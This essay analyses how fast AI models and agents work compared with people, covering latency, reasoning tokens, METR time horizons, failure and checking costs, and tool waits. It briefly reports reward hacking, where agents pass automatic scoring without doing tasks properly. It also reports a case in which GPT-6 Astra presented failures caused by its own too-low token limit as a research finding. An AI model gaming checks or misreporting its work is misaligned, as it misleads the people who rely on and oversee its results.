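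Very long inputs slow some models down. In the traditional design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text quadruples that part of the computation. Epoch AI found this pattern in the OpenAI models, while the two Claude models' reading time grew almost in proportion to length. If the curves are extended to ten million tokens, far more than these models accept, two GPT-5.6 models would take 1.7 to 2.2 seconds to read each additional 10,000 tokens, which is still about 900 to 1,100 times faster than a person.

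The test measured how quickly a model can take in text, not how well it understood it. Every prompt ended by telling the model to reply immediately with the single word "OK". A person who spends 45 hours reading a long book usually thinks about it along the way, while a model may need to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it can answer a hard question about the same text. But few people would read 640,000 words to find one fact. They would use the index, which would make their effective speed much higher than 238 words per minute.

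Models read much faster than they write, so their speed advantage over people is larger when more of a job is reading. Suppose a job requires 5,000 tokens of thought from either a person or GPT-6 Astra. If they have to read only 1,000 tokens first, the person takes 13 minutes and the model just under two, making the model 7 times as fast. If they have to read 100,000 tokens, the person takes nearly five and a half hours, while the model still takes under two minutes and is about 170 times as fast. The model's advantage should be much larger for reviewing a pile of contracts than for solving a short, difficult puzzle.

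### Reacting more slowly than a person

Speed in conversation depends on how soon a reply begins. *Ultra Instinct* put the time to first token in 2025 at about half a second for a typical large model and 200 to 400 milliseconds for smaller ones. Voice models took 500 to 1,000 milliseconds to respond after the user stopped speaking. The essay estimates that people in natural conversation react to each other every 100 to 200 milliseconds. By that measure, the voice models took 2.5 to 10 times as long as a person to respond.

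The most capable models of late 2026 take even longer when they reason before answering. At its lowest effort setting, Fable 5.1 took 2.27 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, and GPT-6 Astra took 3.07. Both times are more than 20 times Hanson's figure for human reaction time, a tenth of a second. An em running at 1,000x would react over 20,000 times faster than Fable 5.1.

Turning reasoning off shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it. Extending Epoch AI's curves back to an empty prompt gives a delay of about 0.5 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 1.8 seconds for Claude Opus 5. These values are rough because the shortest prompts Epoch AI reports testing had around 50,000 tokens. They suggest that much of the delay on a short request has little to do with how fast the model reads. The request has to travel to a data centre and wait for a free slot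 before the model can start.

A two-second delay hardly matters to someone asking for help with a letter, but it matters a great deal in physical control. *Ultra Instinct* estimates that people decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet about ten times per second. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, 7 metres in half a second and 32 metres in the time Fable 5.1 takes to begin an answer. Nobody could drive safely by asking such a model what to do at each moment.

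A small model running on the vehicle or robot itself can react much faster, because it avoids the trip to the data centre and each pass takes less time. It is hard to combine this speed with good judgement. *Ultra Instinct* gives the example of an emotional conversation, in which a good listener notices a brief change of expression, remembers what the other person said an hour ago and thinks hard about how to respond. Its author knows of models that can do each of these things but none that does all three at once, and suggests rethinking how designers divide work between the fast and slow parts of a system.

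Providers can also shorten the wait on shared hardware, but this lowers total output. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving*, they typically aim for a first token within half a second to two seconds in chat, and within 200 milliseconds for voice and coding assistants. To keep these delays short, the software splits long inputs into pieces and works on other users' replies in between. In the paper's test of a 32-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia H20 chips, with contexts of about 64,000 tokens, the chips produced a total of 2,050 tokens per second with the smallest pieces and 5,130 when the software processed each input whole.

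According to the same study, providers aim for 10 to 20 tokens per second once a reply has begun, to match human reading speed. That equals 450 to 900 words per minute, two to four times the average reading speed. A human reader gains little from faster output, so providers have little reason to speed up models for chat alone. An agent, which reads its own output, can use any additional speed.

### Reasoning that the user doesn't see

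A fast model is slow to answer when it first writes out its reasoning, which users may see only in summary or not at all. The effect is clear in Artificial Analysis' results for GPT-6 Astra, which produces tokens at almost the same speed at every effort setting.

Multiplying the wait by the output speed gives a rough estimate of how many tokens the model writes before it starts to answer. The last column is 500 tokens divided by the total time a user waits for an answer of that length.

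| Effort setting | Intelligence Index score | Wait for answer to begin | Tokens written first (estimated) | Answer tokens per second of total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 seconds | 150 | 38 |
| Medium | 52 | 5.9 seconds | 270 | 30 |
| High | 55 | 37 seconds | 1,800 | 11 |
| Extra high | 55 | 97 seconds | 4,500 | 4.7 |
| Maximum | 57 | 200 seconds | 9,000 | 2.4 |

At maximum effort, the user gets 2.4 tokens of answer per second, which is slower than ordinary speech. A person who started talking immediately would finish the same 500 tokens in two and a half minutes, before the model had started its answer.

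But that person would not have thought about the question. Someone who silently thought through 9,000 tokens at 380 words per minute would start speaking after 18 minutes, compared with 200 seconds for the model. The model's delay is long for a reaction but short for that much thinking. Counting every token makes sense for estimating how fast the model thinks, but only the delay matters for knowing when the answer will arrive.

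The comparison also assumes that all 9,000 tokens are useful. Going from high to maximum effort made the wait more than five times as long and raised the model's score from 55 to 57. Some of the extra reasoning presumably repeats earlier steps, and a skilled person might need far fewer words to reach the same answer. If the person could solve the problem in 1,700 tokens of thought, the person and the model would finish at about the same time, even though the model thinks more than five times as fast.

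A developer can therefore make a model finish sooner by training it to reason more briefly, even if its output speed stays the same. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens than before. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models offered most of the best available combinations of high scores and low token use, and that Fable 5.2 was the only model from another company to offer any.

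The wait also varies from one measurement to the next. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* put it at 214 seconds on 5 November and 200 seconds on 23 November. The median for comparably priced models on the later date was 12.6 seconds, which is long enough for most users to notice but much shorter, so GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort is an extreme case.

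### Tokens, arithmetic or finished work?

Ege Erdil thinks that counting tokens per second overstates how fast models think. A program that picks words at random could produce them very quickly, while better text generally takes more time per token because it needs a larger model. When Erdil made this argument, GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5, but Erdil considered it the faster thinker on any difficult task. Erdil prefers to compare how much arithmetic systems do per second, because the abilities of neural networks depend closely on how much computation they use.

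This largely removes the advantage. Erdil uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the human brain. A model does roughly two operations per weight for each token, so one with 70 billion weights does

2 × 70 billion × 100 tokens per second = 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per second

when it writes 100 tokens per second. That is about a seventieth of the brain's estimated rate, whereas the token count made the same model 12 times faster than human thought. It would have to write about 7,000 tokens per second just to equal a person, and seven million to reach 1,000x.

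One objection is that the figures for the brain and for a chip measure different things. A chip's rating is the number of multiplications it can perform, while the brain's figure is a guess at how much arithmetic it would take to imitate what neurons do. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of that arithmetic start at 10¹⁵ and rise by many orders of magnitude for more detailed models. A method that needs less arithmetic might produce the same thoughts, just as a calculator multiplies with far less machinery than a person uses. Erdil agrees that software could become more efficient but thinks the computation today's models need is still worth comparing.

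OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many weights GPT-6 Astra has, so outsiders can time its answers but can't calculate how much arithmetic goes into them.

Critics of Erdil's view prefer to compare finished work. They argue that if a person and a model can both solve a problem, whichever solves it sooner is faster at it, however much arithmetic each used. One critic noted that 50 tokens per second is about 18,000 lines of code per hour, easily 100 times what an average developer writes, but conceded that models at the time could produce little beyond routine code. That concession is already out of date, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a demanding test of software engineering.

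Erdil answered that by this logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. Erdil argued that people want a general notion of thinking speed because they use it to predict that AI will speed up history, which speed on one narrow task can't establish. The critics replied that the comparison should use the hardest tasks that both people and AI can do. An AI can speed up research only once it can do research, and then one can compare how long it takes with how long people take. They estimated that the models of that time were 10 to 100 times faster than people on the tasks both could solve.

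The critics have the stronger argument about speed. Someone waiting for a proof or a repaired program cares when it arrives, and a model that produces it with less arithmetic than a brain needs is efficient as well as fast. Erdil's measure is more useful for predicting how much hardware an ability will need.

But Erdil's point about quality also limits what we can conclude from finished work. Chess programs once took longer than strong human players to find an equally good move, because they had to search a huge number of positions. Extra reasoning can slow a language model in the same way. It may answer an easy question in a few seconds, much faster than a person, but a problem near the limit of its abilities may take so many tokens or failed attempts that it is no longer faster.

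## How long do agents take to finish a task, once their errors are counted?

An agent that succeeds at a software task usually finishes several times faster than a skilled person would. But agents fail fairly often, and then someone has to notice the failure and either start again or take over. Suppose an agent gets through an eight-hour task 20 times faster than a person. If half of its attempts fail and every attempt takes a person an hour to check, it delivers a correct result only about three times faster on average.

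### What counts as an eight-hour task

Much of the evidence about agents and long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four.)
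2. The agent attempts each task six times, with a limit on tokens and time.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve has a simple form, which Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes as

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

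The hours in "an eight-hour task" are the hours a human would need. METR stresses that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that people often mistake it for how long an agent can run. An agent might take 20 minutes or all night to finish an eight-hour task.

The people METR times are skilled but new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in an ordinary job, in which case they also overstate an agent's speed-up over that expert. For example, if a contractor needs eight hours and an employee who knows the code needs two, an agent four times faster than the contractor is only as fast as the employee.

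Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a May 2026 METR risk report on the best models at the time, including some unreleased ones.

| Models | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
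|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Best public models, February to March 2026 | about 12 hours | about 1.5 hours |
| Best unreleased models, same period | probably 16 hours or more | probably 3 to 4 hours |

The recent figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it noted that the newest models fail relatively few of them, and it calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra adds that the human completion times for the longest tasks are more often guesses.

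ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much those human times matter. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28. The doubling time was much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

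### How long the agents run

Researchers have published far more about whether agents succeed than about how long they take. METR says only that agents are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". It doesn't publish exact run times, because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the software around it.

METR attributes agents' speed advantage largely to their taking fewer actions. Agents look up less and can often write a program in one go, where a person would build it up in stages. The second reason METR lists is that many agents also write code faster than people do.

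The comparison covers only successful runs, which probably come disproportionately from tasks that suit agents. A failed run can take a long time before it stops.

In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, and compared the scores of agents and human experts given the same total time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high.

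No single speed-up factor can describe that result. A person who simply worked ten times faster would do 20 hours of work in a two-hour budget and 320 hours in a 32-hour one, and would outperform people working at normal speed in both. The agents of 2024 found decent solutions quickly but then gained little from more time, while the people kept improving theirs.

Agents have since improved a great deal at long tasks. METR still uses RE-Bench tasks, and by early 2026 its 50% horizon for the best public models was longer than the eight hours each RE-Bench expert had worked. On tasks like these, people probably now need well over eight hours to overtake agents. A horizon can't confirm this, because it is based on the chance of meeting a fixed standard, not on whether people or agents would do better with more time.

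Some newer results include both time and success rate, such as OpenAI's for OSWorld 2.0, a test in which agents operate ordinary computer programs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 72.6% of tasks at roughly 40 minutes per attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Dividing time by success rate gives about 55 minutes per success for Astra and 114 for Sol. Counting failures increases Astra's speed advantage from 1.9 times to 2.1 times. The attempt times come from latency simulations, and OpenAI gives no human times for comparison.

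### Adding failures and checks

The same division works for comparing an agent with a person, once it includes the time someone spends checking the result:

effective time = (run time + checking time) ÷ success rate

Dividing by the success rate accounts for repeated attempts, assuming that each attempt is equally likely to succeed and that the check catches every failure.

If an agent spends 24 minutes on a task that takes a person eight hours, it appears to be 20 times faster. If it succeeds half the time and a person spends an hour checking each attempt, each attempt takes 84 minutes including the check. The user needs two attempts on average, so a correct result takes an average of 2.8 hours, a speed-up of about 2.9x. If a program can check each attempt in one minute, the average falls to 50 minutes and the speed-up is 9.6x.

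| Agent's raw speed | Success rate | Time per check | Effective time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20x | 100% | none | 24 minutes | 20x |
| 20x | 50% | 1 minute | 50 minutes | 9.6x |
| 20x | 50% | 1 hour | 2.8 hours | 2.9x |
| 1,000x | 50% | 1 hour | 2.0 hours | 4.0x |
| 20x | 90% | 1 hour | 1.6 hours | 5.1x |
| 20x | 50% | 4 hours | 8.8 hours | 0.9x |

If each check takes an hour, making the agent 50 times faster saves less time than raising its success rate to 90%. At 1,000x, the agent takes about half a minute, and nearly all the remaining time is spent checking. If a check takes longer than 3.6 hours, the person would finish sooner by doing the task unaided.

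An em would lose much less time, because another em running at 1,000 times human speed could check its work in a few seconds. A second agent can also check an agent's work, but this helps only if it reliably notices the first one's mistakes.

Imperfect checks make an agent look faster than it is. Suppose the hour-long check misses one failure in five. The user now accepts 60% of attempts instead of 50%, so the average time falls from 2.8 to 2.3 hours, but one accepted result in six is wrong. The time later lost to these errors could easily exceed the half hour saved.

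Automatic checks have this problem too. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs that its automatic scoring had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Many such cases involve reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task properly. If 16% of the successes in the example were illegitimate, the true success rate would be 42% instead of 50%, and the effective time with a perfect hour-long check would rise from 2.8 to 3.3 hours.

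### When trying again doesn't help

The formula's weakest assumption is probably that every attempt has the same chance of success. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was close to 50%, but someone who kept retrying a task it always failed would never have got a finished result.

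Suppose the eight-hour tasks in the example split in the same way, with a 50% chance of success on the mixed third. The user lets the agent try once, spends an hour checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent failed. Half the tasks take 84 minutes. The other half take 84 minutes plus eight hours, so the average is 5.4 hours and the speed-up is about 1.5x instead of 2.9x. A second attempt before giving up leaves the average almost unchanged, because it saves about as much time on the mixed tasks as it wastes on the hopeless ones.

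One-minute checks help less than before. Retries now take so little time that the best policy is to make three or four, but the average task still takes 3.8 hours, a speed-up of 2.1x instead of 9.6x. If a person has to spend eight hours on one task in three, the speed-up cannot exceed 3x, even if the agent and the check take no time.

Knowing in advance which tasks the agent can't do would therefore save time. With the hour-long check, a user who did those tasks, a third of the total, by hand from the start would average about 4.1 hours per task, or 2.0x.

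The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Part of the agreement may come from technical faults that affect a whole batch of runs, but much of it presumably comes from tasks that a given model either can or can't do.

### Does every extra hour carry the same risk?

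Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule for this, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human minutes. The success rate then halves with every further horizon length:

success rate = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls the 50% horizon the agent's half-life. An agent with an eight-hour half-life has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's eight hours of work, and the same chance on Tuesday if Monday went well. Its chance of finishing both days' work is 25%, and its chance of finishing a 40-hour week is about 3%.

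One would expect this if a task were a chain of steps, any of which could ruin the whole attempt, and the agent rarely recovered from a mistake. Under the rule, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon one seventieth. An agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

In 2025 the evidence for the rule was fairly good. The rule fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 0.25 times the 50% horizon, not far from the predicted 0.32.

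Later results fit the rule less well. Metavert reports that across recent models the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. For the best public models of early 2026, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours from a 50% horizon of 12 hours, more than twice METR's estimate of 1.5 hours. As tasks get longer, the success rate drops earlier than the rule predicts, then declines more slowly.

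Zhao describes attempts to fit a more flexible curve,

success rate = exp(−(*t* ÷ *s*)^κ)

where *s* sets the time scale. When κ is 1, this is Ord's rule. When κ is below 1, the failure rate drops as tasks get longer. One set of fits gives κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Starting from a task with a 50% success rate, doubling its length would leave 25% under Ord's rule, 27% to 35% for the models, and 41% for people. Ord accepted this in 2026, writing that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

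Research summarised by MIT Sloan, which used tasks other than METR's, found an even gentler decline, with success rates falling by only six or seven percentage points when tasks became ten times longer. The best models in that study succeeded on just over 70% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Under Ord's rule, their success rate would fall to about 3% on 15-hour tasks, whereas a drop of seven points would leave it at more than 60%.

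Difficulty doesn't rise smoothly with task length within METR's data either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 30-minute horizon to a five-hour one is therefore a much bigger improvement than going from three minutes to 30, even though both are tenfold increases.

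None of this shows that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a particular task. Zhao points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest, and the failure rate within each group is constant. Average success is 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, but only because nearly all the eight-hour tasks that agents complete are easy ones.

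Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate within each task were constant, the task length at which all four of four runs succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix is the same at every length. In the averages Zhao cites, that length is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Repeated runs therefore agree more often than they would under a constant failure rate, and under a falling rate they would agree even less often.

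On Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the risk rises as an agent works through a task, which is the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. Another possible explanation is that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. The result holds for five leading models in METR's original data, but in the newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao thinks settling the question would require experiments on the same task at several lengths.

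The shape of the curve matters more than its cause to someone deciding whether to use an agent. The table below compares the speed-up under Ord's rule with the speed-up under the flattest curve fitted to leading models (κ = 0.6). It assumes that the agent runs at 20x, checks are instant, and attempts are independent.

| Task length ÷ 50% horizon | Success, Ord's rule | Speed-up | Success, κ = 0.6 | Speed-up |
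|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 14x | 63% | 13x |
| 1 | 50% | 10x | 50% | 10x |
| 2 | 25% | 5x | 35% | 7x |
| 4 | 6% | 1.3x | 20% | 4x |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.08x | 9% | 1.8x |

Under Ord's rule, an agent running at 20x human speed becomes slower than a person on tasks longer than about 4.3 times its horizon. Running it at 1,000x would raise that limit only to ten times its horizon, because each additional horizon length doubles the number of attempts needed. With the flatter curve, a fast agent stays useful on much longer tasks, as long as checks are quick and retries are independent.

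### Fast work that isn't good enough

METR's main set consists of self-contained tasks that a program can score. Ordinary jobs also include many tasks that only a person can judge. On those tasks, agents are often quick but produce work that nobody would accept.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October study in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it.

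Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

With a success rate of zero, the effective-time formula gives an infinite time, so running the agent again is pointless. The person has to repair the draft instead, and the total becomes

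run time + checking time + repair time

If the agent takes 24 minutes to do the eight-hour task, checking its work takes an hour and repairs take three hours, the total is 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8x. If repairs took more than 6.6 hours, using the agent would take longer than doing the task without it. A score of 65% doesn't measure how long the repairs take. Hong and colleagues suspect that models may be collecting the easier points and leaving the harder work undone.

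Some mistakes are also hard to find. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the write-up might take a long time to trace the failures to the token limit.

AI companies have begun to publish similar figures about their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's internal use of coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of the time on complex code for running models. If an attempt and its check took 84 minutes in both cases, a success would take 1.8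 hours on average for the first kind of work and 5.6 for the second.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict the long horizons people infer from benchmarks. Naam converts scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026. Naam's estimates are about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the benchmark figure is 133 and 177 times as long. Part of the gap comes from comparing the leading models with others. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

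On its own, a 12-minute horizon makes the agents seem much weaker than they are. Under Ord's rule, it would mean a half-life of 37 minutes and a success rate of 1% to 11% on tasks of two to four hours, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks. An 80% horizon becomes very short whenever an agent can't do about a fifth of the work, however short the tasks, even if it does well on much of the rest. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible for anyone.

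In November 2026, METR published an update on the AI abilities that matter for AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful. An agent could produce a hundred such designs in an afternoon, but someone would still have to read them all to check whether any were useful.

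Agents can save time on tasks where their work meets the required standard. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its study because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. A person can also check a simple chart in a few seconds, so checking uses up little of the time saved.

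## How much time do agents spend waiting for tools, experiments and people?

Even an agent that makes no mistakes has to wait for things outside the model, such as a test suite, a slow website or a person's approval. In traces from 2026, calls to the model usually take up the largest part of a run, but 22% to 62% of the time is spent on other things. An infinitely fast model would therefore finish the same jobs only 1.6 to 4.5 times faster. Laboratory experiments and human decisions can hold an agent up for much longer.

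### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. The same limit applies to an agent whose thinking gets faster while its surroundings don't.

Count the original job as one unit of time. Thinking takes a share *f* of it, and everything else takes the remaining 1 − *f*. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, it takes only *f*/*s*, but the rest still takes 1 − *f*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

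overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose thinking takes up 90% of the time a job requires and becomes 1,000 times faster. The job now takes 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of its original time, so it speeds up about 9.9x. If thinking takes up only half of the time, the overall speed-up stays below 2x however fast thinking becomes, because the other half takes as long as before. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the original time, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

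| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10x faster | Thinking 1,000x faster | Thinking 1,000,000x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.9x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 91x | 100x |
| 99.9% | 9.9x | 500x | 999x |

A worker who thinks 1,000 times faster gets at least half the benefit only if waiting takes no more than 0.1% of the original time, or 29 seconds of an eight-hour day. Hanson's factory far exceeds that limit because physical work takes 27 of its 30 days, or 90% of the time.

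The share *f* must be measured for the worker used as the baseline. The programmer in the earlier example thinks for 110 minutes and waits ten for tests, so thinking is 92% of the job. An agent that thinks ten times faster needs 11 minutes of thought and the same ten minutes of tests. Waiting rises from 8% of the time to 48%, and even faster thinking could make this agent at most 2.1 times faster overall.

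### Where an agent's run time goes

*AgentLens* (2026) compares agent frameworks, the software that calls a model in a loop. Waiting for the model took from 47% of the run time in Agno to 78% in Swarm. Running tools took about 22% to 43%.

The share of time spent on tools also depends on the kind of work. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that local tools took an average of 39% of the time in three sets of coding tasks, but 62% in question answering, where the agent had to search a local collection of documents. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found smaller shares in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*. The highest was 28.7% in GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, where fetching and searching web pages added to the tool time.

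Starting an agent can take longer than running its tools. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a typical task lasted about eight minutes, and 31% to 48% of that time was spent starting the agent and its container, the isolated environment in which it runs commands. Tools took 13% to 24%, and the model took the remaining 40% to 45%.

The last two columns below apply Amdahl's law to these figures, treating everything except model calls as fixed.

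| Study | Work | Time outside the model | Overall speed-up, model 10x faster | Overall speed-up, instant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentLens* | Swarm framework | 22% | 3.4x | 4.5x |
| Yuan and colleagues | GAIA, highest tool share | 29% | 2.8x | 3.5x |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Coding | 39% | 2.2x | 2.6x |
| *AgentLens* | Agno framework | 53% | 1.7x | 1.9x |
| *AgentCgroup* | Short tasks, including start-up | 55–60% | 1.6–1.7x | 1.7–1.8x |
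| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Question answering with retrieval | 62% | 1.5x | 1.6x |

The studies used different models and hardware, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The slower the model, the smaller the tools' share of the total time. Yuan and colleagues ran models of 27 and 31 billion parameters on two H100s, and a faster service would have raised that share. Individual tasks also differ widely from the averages. In *AgentCgroup*, tools took from 0% to 86% of the time after the agent had started.

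Benchmarks like these are also tidier than ordinary work. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own projects. On average, the agent took 4.3 minutes to handle a request, calling the model about nine times and using tools about eleven times. Only 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools.

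Some of the time that these studies attribute to the model is spent waiting for its first token, which Zhu and colleagues estimate takes 3.1 seconds to arrive. In a typical step, the model then writes only 214 tokens before it calls a tool. At Codex's median speed of 61 tokens per second, writing them takes about 3.5 seconds. If writing were instant but the initial delay stayed the same, each model call would be only about twice as fast. The "instant model" column therefore assumes that providers also eliminate the queue and the network delay.

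### The two- to threefold limit attributed to Jeff Dean

At Nvidia's GTC 2026 conference, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, discussed the same problem with his Nvidia counterpart, Bill Dally. In *Your AI Is 50x Faster. You're Getting 2x*, a video about AI at work, Jones (2026) says Dean estimated that even an infinitely fast model would make people only two to three times more productive, because tools would use up the rest of the gain. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* covers the same conversation and reports Dean's warning that a compiler's start-up time, which human programmers rarely notice, will seriously delay agents. It doesn't include the productivity estimate, so that number is second-hand.

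A speedup limit of two to three times is still plausible. By Amdahl's law, it means that tools take between a third and a half of the time, which is near the middle of the measured range. Jones attributes most of an agent's time to tools. That fits the retrieval tasks, and *AgentCgroup* if start-up is included, but in most of the other measurements the model took longer than the tools.

Dally expects Nvidia to run fairly large models at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second by cutting the delay in its routers to under 50 nanoseconds. If a model that now writes 50 tokens per second reached 10,000, it would be 200 times faster, but a coding agent whose tools now take 39% of its time would finish only about 2.5 times as fast. An instant model would raise that to 2.6 times, so nearly all further gains would have to come from faster tools.

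### Software built for people

Much of this delay exists because programmers wrote the tools for human users. A person who starts a compiler a few dozen times a day has little reason to care whether each run takes two seconds or a fifth of a second. Jensen Huang makes the same point in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*. He expects AI to use Excel, Photoshop, databases and chip-design programs, and wants to speed up all of them because AI is fast.

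Rebuilding these tools is ordinary engineering, and some of it is under way. Jones's examples include TypeScript 7, a rewrite of a popular programming tool that should run more than ten times faster. Another is BranchFS, which lets an agent copy a set of files in under a third of a second, try something on the copy and then discard it. OpenAI offers containers that stay running between uses. Jones says business software from companies such as Salesforce and SAP has barely begun to change.

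Containers that stay running could make agents much faster. Suppose an agent spends 40% of its time on container start-up, 18% on tools and 42% on the model. Removing start-up alone would make the agent about 1.7 times as fast, and so would an infinitely fast model alone. Both together would make it about 5.6 times as fast.

Faster models make it more valuable to speed up the software around agents. Jones, by contrast, thinks improving the existing software is futile, because the next model will be so much faster that the software becomes the bottleneck again. But suppose the software takes 30 minutes of a 100-minute run. Making it three times faster saves 20 minutes, for a speed-up of 1.25x. If the model first becomes five times faster, the run takes 44 minutes, and saving the same 20 minutes gives a speed-up of 1.8x.

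Providers could also let replies take longer to begin, instead of keeping the wait short as they do for human readers. *Human-Less LLM Serving* found that this change raised total output by 20% when agents sent long requests one after another, but by only 2% with simulated human traffic. The paper argues that agents lose nothing, since writing a reply takes far longer than waiting for its first token. But in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the two took about equally long, so a provider that lengthened the wait could produce more text in total and still slow every agent down.

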